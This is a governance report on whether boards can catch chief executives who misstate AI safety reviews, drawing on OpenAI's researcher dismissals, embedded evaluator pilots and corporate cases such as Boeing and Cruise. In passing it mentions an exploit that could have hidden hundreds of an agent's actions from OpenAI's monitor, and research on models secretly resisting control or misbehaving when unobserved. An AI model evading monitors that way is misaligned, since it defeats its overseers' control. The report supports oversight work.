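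Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reports a monthly update. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, though they don't have to share a report with an officer or director it accuses. This quarterly sharing is the part of SB 53 most likely to bring a skipped review to a board's attention, since directors would receive the report even if nobody thought to tell them. But a quarter is a long time for an unreviewed model to be in use, and the law doesn't plainly forbid showing a report to the chief executive it accuses.

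SB 53 does not protect many of the people who might know the truth. It would not cover an assistant who saw an email from the panel refusing approval, or a contractor. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a supervisor or the government. That law would protect the assistant if skipping the review broke the company's published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. If the review was only an internal custom, neither law would clearly apply.

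*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites an open letter of June 2024 by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, when many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

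A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further than SB 53. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, whatever their role, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report a security weakness that might let someone steal AI technology, a violation of federal AI law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. As introduced, the bill protects reports to federal regulators, law enforcement and Congress, and to people inside the company with the authority to investigate. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November.

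Neither SB 53 nor the bill lists outside safety organisations such as METR among those an employee may tell.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three researchers who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni also worked on that investigation and studied whether models misbehave when nobody is watching. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

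Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired, wrote that the company's head of safety called him into a meeting and said the company no longer trusted him, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). A security guard took his badge and walked him out. He says he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and was given no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang says the stated reason for her firing was that she had accessed an executive's email.

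On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies responsible for safety, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they kept within the company's working norms at the time. They write that Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies on the Hugging Face investigation while the company was still developing them. Balesni was working with other companies to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

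According to their account of the email, Wang had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting and asked for her access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to do so. Her software mixed the two inboxes. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. The three also deny leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They had also heard rumours about a shared "board-level memo", which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

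OpenAI said it dismissed the three after "a thorough investigation" found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not give more specific reasons, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI later told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

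The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not published the policies, the investigation's findings or an example of what the researchers shared. Employers often keep such details private, sometimes to protect the people they dismiss, but these three have asked for the specifics. The three also confirm part of OpenAI's account. Wang opened a message she should not have seen, and Korbak and Balesni were in close contact with outsiders. The two sides disagree about whether any of that broke a rule.

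Records that OpenAI already has could settle most of this. Wang's request to IT should have left a dated ticket, and the mail system should show how many of the executive's messages she opened. Korbak's messages to METR can be compared with the written policy in force on the day he sent them. If the policy was still a draft, it is hard to call it clear. The board members Balesni says he was talking to could confirm or deny his account.

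Even proof of a violation would not fully explain a dismissal, because a company may enforce a rule against someone it finds inconvenient and overlook the same conduct in others. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. The best test would be to compare his treatment with that of employees outside the safety teams who made similar mistakes.

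One of their fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR, though it was narrower than METR had proposed.

### What the dismissals mean for staff who could correct a leader

Employees who don't know why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers may still become more careful about what they say inside the company, and if they can't tell which conversations with outsiders are allowed, the safest course is to have none. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they "could be next, without being told why". Wang is hardly neutral, but vague reasons would have much the same effect even if OpenAI had acted fairly. The company would have done better to tell its staff exactly which rule the researchers broke, even without naming who broke it.

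According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. SB 53 makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove for the employees it covers. If they show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

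The three researchers probably count as covered employees, given their jobs. But Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI objected to communication with outside organisations, which SB 53 does not protect. The researchers would have a better case if they could show that OpenAI really acted because they had warned their managers about a specific and substantial danger.

For a board, the most worrying detail is that the letter reached the Safety and Security Committee after the dismissals. It is unclear whether the directors knew about them beforehand. If one of the three people dismissed had also known that a chief executive had misreported a safety review, the directors would have lost a witness, and anyone else who knew would have had a new reason to keep quiet. Before a company dismisses a member of its safety staff, its safety committee should see the evidence and an outside director should interview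 the person. This would delay some justified dismissals by a few days, but the company could cut off the person's access to sensitive files in the meantime.

### The evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, had already tried a version of this at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each group tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in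 its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

The pilot shows both what evaluators can find with inside access and who learns of their findings. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. It is unclear from the published account whether the directors received the full report. If they did not, only management within OpenAI knew how bad the findings were.

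OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four groups are better in some respects. The table shows whom each group would tell, and whether it could have caught a chief executive's false claim that a review had taken place.

| Evaluator and task | Timing | Who receives the findings | Could it catch the false claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December 2026 | The Safety and Security Committee in full; the public with redactions | Possibly, if the review was among the documents it sees |
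| Apollo Research: whether models secretly resist control | Four months | The public, with possible redactions | Only by accident |
| METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase agreed; a second assessment still under discussion | OpenAI, with public reporting planned | Only by accident |
| Goodfire: what happens inside models during training | Continuing collaboration | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication | Very unlikely |

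Transluce's agreement with OpenAI gives directors the most help. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit says the Safety and Security Committee will receive its complete, unredacted findings, and that it can take concerns directly to the committee if talks with OpenAI's managers fail. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot. It will also see documents from OpenAI's safety cases, so it might notice if one cites a test nobody ran. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce promises to publish which requests OpenAI declined, which should make an unreasonable refusal embarrassing.

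The pilot will end in mid-January 2027 if it starts on time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a longer assessment early that year, and the terms thezvi quotes include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. That information would bring a board much closer to learning whether it had been misled. An evaluator who traced a release back through its tests and approvals would quickly find a missing review.

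Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits on its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But Boise State Public Radio reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation if someone it has not pre-approved contacts them. That would be an obstacle for an employee who wanted to tell them about a skipped review. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to more people, but that would not reassure an employee who doesn't want the chief executive to know she has spoken.

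AI companies worry that evaluators could take valuable information to competitors, and OpenAI has reason to be cautious because a skilled researcher may well go to work for one. But the pre-approved list restricts the people most likely to know of a false statement, and a confidentiality agreement would deal with much of the commercial risk. The board could also let employees tell the assessors about suspected false reports without going through management, as long as the assessors shared what they heard only with the safety committee.

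More access would not solve every problem. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A board can more easily answer a narrow question, such as whether a panel approved a model on a certain date, because a person can check it without reading thousands of pages.

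Anthropic's evaluators should also be judged on whether they could find a missing approval. Employee-level access would probably let them do so if it included the company's release and review records. The directors would benefit only if the evaluators could report to them without going through Dario Amodei. It would also help to send the findings to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees might otherwise never see them.

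### The White House accord and Illinois's audits

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitment under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

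The committee may prove the most useful part of the accord, at least for Google, Meta and xAI, which had no publicly known committee of this kind. An auditor who reports to such a committee can give it findings that the chief executive would prefer to suppress. If the auditor reports to the chief executive instead, the chief executive can read the findings first and decide how to describe them to the board. A company could also satisfy the wording of the accord by hiring an auditor to examine its security systems and never asking whether its safety reviews took place, so the directors themselves should instruct the auditor to check this.

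The four assessors at OpenAI are a weak substitute for such an auditor. As thezvi points out, none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A model can pass every test from Apollo or METR even if the chief executive falsely told the board that a review had taken place.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A legal requirement is harder to drop than a voluntary promise, and auditors could compare each year's findings with the previous year's. An auditor could catch a false claim about a review by checking releases against approvals, provided the findings go directly to the outside directors. But if a company skipped a review just after an audit, the auditor might not find out for a year, and by then the company could have replaced the model. Directors can start comparing releases against approvals themselves now, and if they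 did so every month, they would know about a skipped review within weeks.

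## What have boards in other industries done when leaders misstated safety?

In the best-known cases, boards acted only after an outsider exposed the false statement, and they then let the leader leave on fairly gentle terms. Boeing's directors kept Dennis Muilenburg as chief executive for thirteen months after a newspaper reported that the company had withheld safety information about the 737 MAX. Volkswagen and the driverless taxi company Cruise lost their chief executives within weeks of being caught by regulators.

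Boards can act quickly on simpler lies. Yahoo's chief executive left ten days after a shareholder revealed that he had claimed a degree he didn't have. Studies of accounting fraud find that nearly all the managers whom regulators blame lose their jobs, but those studies leave out managers who were never caught.

### Boeing and Dennis Muilenburg

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A week later Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and chairman, told the directors by email, "We believe the 737 MAX fleet is safe." On 12 November the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down by itself. The next day Muilenburg told the directors that the article was "categorically false". Boeing told the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has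 ever flown the skies", according to the SEC (2022), the American securities regulator.

Most of what is public about Boeing's directors comes from a Delaware ruling, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021). The judge had to accept the facts as shareholders alleged them, though she could check them against many of Boeing's internal documents.

MCAS relied on a single sensor, and failures of that type of sensor had led to more than 200 incident reports. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix, the existing fleet would have a fatal MCAS crash every two to three years, which matched Boeing's assessment. The SEC found that Boeing publicly praised the plane's safety after identifying MCAS as an "airplane safety issue" in an internal review, and while its engineers were redesigning the system.

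The directors did not have those assessments, but they had the newspaper article, which one of them sent to Muilenburg. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the company's internal safety panel had no way to report to the board. The directors' first call about the crash, on 23 November, was optional, and nobody took minutes. At the December meeting they spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. On 25 February 2019 they decided to put off any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished. Thirteen days later a second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

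Five days after that, the director Arthur Collins proposed giving almost a whole meeting to quality and safety. He wanted to avoid any impression that the board had lost confidence in management, "which we haven't". In April the directors set up a committee on aircraft safety, though its chair was the only director at more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions. They removed Muilenburg as chairman in October. On 5 November his replacement, David Calhoun, was still saying that "Dennis has done everything right". The board voted to dismiss Muilenburg on 22 December, after the FAA had reprimanded him and the New York Times had published a critical article, and Calhoun succeeded him as chief executive.

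Boeing's directors changed the rules less than a month after the second crash but took nine months to remove the chief executive. The new committee was useful, but the board could have created it years earlier. For most of 2019, the directors still got their information from the chief executive, who had twice assured them that the plane was safe.

The directors' choice of successor was also awkward, because they replaced a chief executive accused of misstating the plane's safety with Calhoun, a fellow director accused of misstating how the board had supervised it. Calhoun had told newspapers that the board met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and considered grounding the fleet. Based on the facts alleged, Zurn called these statements knowingly false.

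Boeing's directors called Muilenburg's departure a resignation, and later a retirement, instead of dismissing him for cause. This let him keep share awards worth about $38.6 million. Shareholders argued that the directors were buying his silence about their own failings. Zurn dismissed that claim because she found no evidence that he had threatened to speak out and thought a quiet exit could have served Boeing's interests.

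She let the claim about oversight proceed. According to JD Supra, the case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay the SEC $200 million and Muilenburg agreed to pay $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. His penalty was less than 3% of the value of the shares he had kept. SEC officials said when announcing the orders that he had known of serious safety concerns, but in the orders the SEC found only negligence. It therefore established a misrepresentation, as this report uses the term, but not a lie.

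### Cruise and the pedestrian in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. Cruise told journalists that the other driver had caused the accident and showed them a video that stopped just before its own car reached her. The next day, its staff briefed regulators. They played, or tried to play, a full video of the accident but did not mention what happened after the impact.

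The taxi had stopped briefly and then pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet, because its software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side collision. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the briefings, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Notes from a preparatory meeting described the dragging as "the biggest issue". Poor internet connections kept interrupting the video at the briefings, and no one at Cruise told the regulators what they might have missed. Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also omitted the dragging.

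Quinn Emanuel focused on executives and staff, so it is unclear when the directors learned of the dragging. They must have known of the accusation by 24 October, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit and said the company had concealed the dragging.

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the next day. Kyle Vogt, the founder and chief executive, resigned on 19 November, two months before the lawyers finished. According to Cruise, nine more people left in December, including leaders of the legal, government affairs and safety teams. Its product and communications chiefs also left. The company created the post of chief safety officer, and General Motors, which owned 80% of Cruise according to Fortune (2024), sent in its own managers.

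Cruise's response usefully went further than Boeing's by dealing with the whole group that had handled the briefings. Quinn Emanuel described senior leaders, including Vogt, as disengaged or blind to what regulators needed to know, and complained that there was "no captain of the ship", but it did not find that Vogt had lied. Replacing only the chief executive would have left in place the lawyers and officials who had sat through the briefings without speaking up.

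The fines against Cruise were small. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, when it paid another $500,000 in November 2024 to settle a criminal case. Prosecutors suspended the charge under a three-year agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more than the fines, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024 after spending over $10 billion on it.

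According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise admitted in the criminal case that it gave NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the agency's investigation. Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not show any intent to mislead regulators. The two conclusions partly concern different conduct, since the law firm looked most closely at the spoken briefings and the charge concerned a written report. But the firm had also examined the written reports and blamed the omissions on a paralegal working with little supervision.

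Quinn Emanuel read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but its review had limits. The lawyers did not interview any of the regulators and could not establish which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. Cruise also paid for the work, as *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) points out. Cruise did publish the report, so outsiders could compare it with the later admission. They cannot do the same with WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal, because OpenAI published only a summary.

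### Volkswagen and Martin Winterkorn

Volkswagen told American regulators that its diesel cars met pollution limits. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University found that two of its models emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. For over a year the company blamed the difference on technical problems and unusual driving conditions.

Volkswagen's engineers had installed software that detected official tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit.

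A German company has a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses its executives. Volkswagen's board appears to have learned of the cheating at the same time as the public, when the Environmental Protection Agency announced it on 18 September 2015. How much Winterkorn, the chief executive, knew is still disputed. His staff put a memo about the American results in his weekend reading in May 2014, but Volkswagen said there was no record that he had read it. He also attended a meeting on 27 July 2015 at which managers discussed the problem. Prosecutors in Germany and the United States later charged him with fraud offences, which he denies. His German trial opened in September 2024 but stopped within weeks, without a verdict, after he had an accident.

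Winterkorn resigned on 23 September 2015, five days after the announcement, saying he was not aware of any wrongdoing on his part. The supervisory board's leading members said the same day that he had known nothing about the manipulation, which they couldn't have established in five days. The board then hired lawyers to investigate, and in March 2021 it announced that he had breached his duties from July 2015 on by failing to find out promptly what had happened. He agreed to pay Volkswagen €11.2 million, and insurers paid about €270 million more.

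By then the scandal had cost the company over €30 billion. The early statement gave Winterkorn a ready defence, and the board took years to reach a more critical view. The directors could have accepted his resignation and said that they did not yet know what he knew.

### Two leaders who lied about other things

Scott Thompson became chief executive of Yahoo in January 2012. On 3 May an investor, Daniel Loeb, wrote to the board that Yahoo's filings credited Thompson with a degree in accounting and computer science, though his degree was only in accounting. Yahoo at first called this an "inadvertent error". Thompson left on 13 May without severance pay.

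McDonald's dismissed Steve Easterbrook in November 2019 for breaking company rules by having a relationship with an employee. The directors did so without cause, which let him leave with pay and shares worth roughly $40 million. In July 2020, an anonymous tip led investigators to the company's email server, where they found evidence of sexual relationships with three more employees. The first investigators had searched his phone but not the server, and he had deleted the evidence from the phone.

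McDonald's sued, arguing that Easterbrook had lied to the directors and that they would otherwise have dismissed him for cause. He replied that the company had possessed the emails all along. In December 2021 he apologised and returned cash and shares then worth more than $105 million. The directors had wanted a quick, quiet exit in 2019, but the matter lasted another two years. McDonald's could still recover the money mainly because the evidence was on a server he did not control.

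The table compares how long each leader lasted after the false statement became public, and how easily someone could have proved it.

| Leader | Who exposed it | Days until the leader left | Quickest proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muilenburg, Boeing | A newspaper | 405 | Internal safety assessments |
| Vogt, Cruise | A state regulator | 26 | The full video |
| Winterkorn, Volkswagen | A federal regulator | 5 | Road tests, and the company's own confession |
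| Thompson, Yahoo | A shareholder | 10 | A call to his college |
| Easterbrook, McDonald's | An anonymous tip | Already gone | Emails on the company's server |

Five cases are weak evidence, but how easily a misstatement could be proved explains how quickly boards acted better than the amount of harm does. Thompson lost his job over a false degree faster than Muilenburg did after two MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing's directors could tell themselves that aircraft safety was a technical question on which experts might differ. They also had a selfish reason to wait, because a serious inquiry into what Muilenburg had told them would have raised the question of why they hadn't asked him for more.

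### What the studies count

The largest study of what happens to dishonest managers is about accounting. *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) followed 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for false accounts in 788 cases between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement action, 93% had lost their jobs, and companies had openly fired most of them. Criminal charges were brought against 28%. Managers were more likely to lose their jobs if the fraud had cost shareholders more, and if the company was better governed.

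The 93% figure covers only people the authorities had already blamed. It is therefore little guide to what happens when a leader's guilt is still uncertain, as it usually is when directors have to decide. Enforcement can also take years, and some of these managers would have left in that time anyway.

*The Reputational Penalty for Aggressive Accounting* (Desai, Hogan and Wilkins, 2006) matched 146 companies that had corrected their published accounts in 1997 or 1998 with similar companies that had not, to account for normal management turnover. Within two years, 60% of the companies that made corrections had lost at least one top manager, compared with 35% of the others.

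Boards are similarly split in how they respond to personal misconduct. In *Scoundrels in the C-Suite* (2016), David Larcker and Brian Tayan of Stanford examined 38 episodes between 2000 and 2015 in which a chief executive's behaviour made the news. About a third involved lying to directors or shareholders about personal matters, such as a criminal record or qualifications. The board eventually dismissed the chief executive in 22 of the 38 episodes (58%). With so few cases, a few different decisions would have changed that percentage considerably.

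Boards may have become stricter since. PwC's consulting arm, Strategy&, tracks chief executives at the world's 2,500 largest listed companies. In 2018, for the first time in its records, boards forced out more of them for ethical lapses (39% of forced departures) than for poor financial results (35%). But the #MeToo movement had taken off the year before, so employees may have been reporting more misconduct to boards that had not become stricter.

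*The Consequences of Managerial Indiscretions* (Cline, Walkling and Yore, 2018) reports that companies whose executives were accused of private dishonesty were more likely to have manipulated their earnings and to face unrelated lawsuits and government investigations. This gives some support to directors who treat a lie about one subject as a reason to check others, as OpenAI's did in 2023. But the finding is only a correlation. The study also found that indiscretions were more common at badly governed companies, so bad governance could cause both the indiscretions and the companies' other problems.

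All of this research is limited because it counts only the cases that came to light. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. The paper compares how much fraud came out at former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and at other companies. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had a strong incentive to look for anything Andersen had missed.

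If about a third of dishonest managers get caught, 93% of those lose their jobs, and none of the others do, then only about 31% of dishonest managers would lose their jobs over it. This is a rough illustration because one study counted people and the other counted companies, but it suggests that punishment is much less certain than the 93% figure alone would indicate.

The known cases also make boards look worse than they are, because when directors catch a false safety report and correct it before anyone gets hurt, there is usually no lawsuit or news story. Boeing's failure is famous because it ended in two crashes. Nobody knows how many boards asked for the engineers' assessment, read it and took a product out of service without publicity.

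None of these studies measures how boards respond to false statements about safety. Boards probably act on those less readily than on false accounts, which tend to cost shareholders money when they are exposed. Karpoff and colleagues found that boards were more likely to remove managers whose frauds had been expensive, and a skipped review of an AI model may cost shareholders nothing.

### What carries over to AI companies

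The most directly applicable lesson from Boeing is that directors shouldn't wait for regulators to finish before starting their own inquiry. An AI company's directors could wait indefinitely, because in most cases nobody outside the company would be investigating whether a particular safety review took place. Their inquiry would also be easier than Boeing's, since they could check whether a release has a matching approval, whereas engineers had to judge whether MCAS was safe.

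The McDonald's and Cruise cases show how boards can make an inquiry useful. Investigators should copy the company's records before the leader can delete anything, and they should interview both the people who made the statement and those who received it. Directors should not comment on the leader's innocence until that work is done. If they need to remove the leader sooner, they can write the exit agreement so that the company recovers the severance if the leader turns out to have lied.

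Of these companies, Cruise may be the one that works most like an AI developer. Luu, who published a condensed version of the Quinn Emanuel report, says that the behaviour it condemned is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most of the big ones. If that's right, an AI company's staff may sincerely believe they have been candid when they have shared a document and waited for questions. A board that wants staff to volunteer bad news will have to tell them so.

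Other lessons don't apply to some AI companies because their founders hold so much power. Vogt founded Cruise, but General Motors owned most of it and had managers ready to send in. Google DeepMind's parent company could also send in managers, but nobody could at Meta or xAI, where the founder controls the votes.

The Volkswagen case suggests that voting power isn't always enough to remove a popular chief executive if others with a say in the company want him to stay. In April 2015 Ferdinand Piëch, the chairman of the supervisory board and a leading member of the family that controlled the company, tried to remove Winterkorn, the chief executive, for reasons unrelated to diesel. Employee representatives, the state of Lower Saxony and Piëch's own cousin backed Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned.

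AI company boards can also struggle to find a successor. Boeing had a director willing to take over, and Volkswagen promoted the head of Porsche two days after Winterkorn resigned, but OpenAI's directors reportedly approached two outsiders who turned them down. AI companies also depend on researchers who can leave and start a competitor more easily than a Boeing engineer could. Murati and Sutskever did so within months. The shortage of candidates makes it more important to prepare a successor in advance, though a chief executive who expects to be removed has little reason to help.

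The largest difference is that regulators could stop each of the other three companies from selling or operating its product. California suspended Cruise's permit, and the FAA grounded the MAX. Volkswagen confessed only after American regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the next year without an explanation. AI companies don't need approval from any American agency to release a model. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a company withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, but this is a weaker threat than grounding a fleet because it affects sales in only one region.

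Even a regulator with that much power can be slow to learn the truth. Boeing admitted to prosecutors in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Volkswagen's regulators missed the cheating for years, until university researchers drove the cars with measuring equipment on board. Outsiders can test a released AI model in much the same way, but those tests can't show that a review never took place. Until an outside body can both inspect an AI company's records and halt a release, the company's directors are less likely than Boeing's were to have the decision forced on them.

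## When is dismissal warranted, and when is a reprimand or a change of policy enough?

A board should normally dismiss a chief executive who knowingly gave it false information about an important safety process. A reprimand can be enough for a careless error, and clearer rules can be enough for a misunderstanding. But directors usually have to act before they know which of these happened. Until they know, they should take safety decisions away from the chief executive, have someone independent establish what the executive knew, and get a successor ready.

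### Should a lie to the board always cost the leader the job?

Helen Toner's comments suggest that a board can be justified in dismissing a chief executive it no longer trusts. By November 2023, she and three other OpenAI directors no longer believed what Sam Altman told them. She called this "a completely unworkable place to be in as a board" in a podcast interview, part of which appears in the forum post *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*. In November 2026, The Verge's Nilay Patel asked her on another podcast whether she would make the same decision to remove Altman again. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that she said "of course", and that the directors had known it would be painful.

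The first argument for strictness is that directors can check little of what a chief executive tells them. If he has lied to them once, they have to verify everything important he says from then on, and people with other jobs can't do that. Discovering one lie also gives them reason to suspect others. And a mild penalty may not deter anyone. If only about a third of lies are discovered, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud, a leader can expect to come out ahead by lying unless the penalty is at least three times as large as the gain, and few reprimands are that severe.

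*OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a commentary on Toner's interview, argues that directors must consider dismissing a leader who lies to them about important things, and must dismiss one who lies to gain control of the board. Altman allegedly told a lie of the second kind when he said that Tasha McCauley wanted Toner to leave. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), argues that Toner's departure would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint allies and keep control permanently. He would have had that majority if Ilya Sutskever had voted with him and Greg Brockman on the remaining board of five. Gwern also assumes that Altman had worked this out, which nobody has shown.

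The strict rule that a board must dismiss any leader who lies to it goes too far if taken literally. A chief executive who claims to have read a report that he only skimmed has lied to the directors, but hardly anyone would dismiss him for it. The rule has to be limited to material statements. Directors could also persuade themselves that a lie was a misunderstanding, because a finding of deceit would force them to dismiss a leader they value.

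According to the same commentary, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought that the directors in the 2023 case meant well but that the issues were not severe enough for dismissal, though he accepted that this was not obvious at the time. The commentary also describes putting the allegations to several AI chatbots, which answered that a reprimand and some policy changes might plausibly have been enough. Chatbots are not much of an authority, but many sensible people would probably say the same. Dismissal is hard to undo, whereas a board that starts with a reprimand can still dismiss the leader later.

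A reprimand works only if the directors can find out whether the leader misrepresents safety practices again, and they rely on him for most of what they know. He also has to be capable of changing. Toner says two executives told the directors in October 2023 that they did not expect Altman to change, though both have since tried to walk back what they said.

Altman's defenders also argue that removing a leader can do more harm than the leader's lie. Mira Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart had Altman not returned, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. Toner has testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that her own choice would help decide it. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, responded to Toner's 2024 interview partly by noting that over 95% of employees had asked for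 Altman back.

The argument about the company's survival can also be made on safety grounds. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have kept building the same kind of models without a charity's board overseeing them. Safety researchers would have lost their teams and their computing power for months. A director who believed this could have voted, for the sake of safety, to keep a leader she thought dishonest.

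The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* reports that Toner told the Wall Street Journal the directors dismissed Altman "to strengthen OpenAI", but that she had also said the company's collapse could be "consistent with the mission". She made the second remark in response to what she called intimidation by a company lawyer. A charity that exists to make AI safe should care about a company only so far as it serves that purpose, so her reasoning is sound, but it is much less clear whether a collapse would have made anyone safer.

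Another problem with keeping a leader because they seem indispensable is that any leader can become harder to replace by failing to train a successor. The difficulty of replacing a leader affects how much a dismissal would harm the company, but it is not evidence that the leader was honest.

Much of the dispute about Altman concerns whether he lied, rather than what should happen to leaders who lie. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Taylor and Lawrence Summers wrote in The Economist in 2024 that they had found him highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. Readers objected that he would naturally be forthcoming with new directors, and that the complaint was about his conduct towards the previous ones. Both points are fair, but six months of good behaviour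 is still some evidence that he could work honestly with a board.

Toner doesn't think replacing one person is enough. She told Patel that the world is in a bad position if its hopes depend on a single person being trustworthy, and she wants structures that involve more people with different views. BGR reported that in 2024 she and McCauley had argued in The Economist that only outside legislation could protect OpenAI from its own excesses, though they stood by the dismissal.

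### What each measure can fix

Directors have more choices than keeping the leader or dismissing him, and they can combine several of them.

| Measure | What the board does | What it can fix | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of the record | Makes the leader send the true facts to everyone who received the false ones | The recipients' mistaken belief | Whatever caused the false statement |
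| Reprimand | Records the fault in writing and warns of the consequences of another | Carelessness | Deceit that the directors can't detect |
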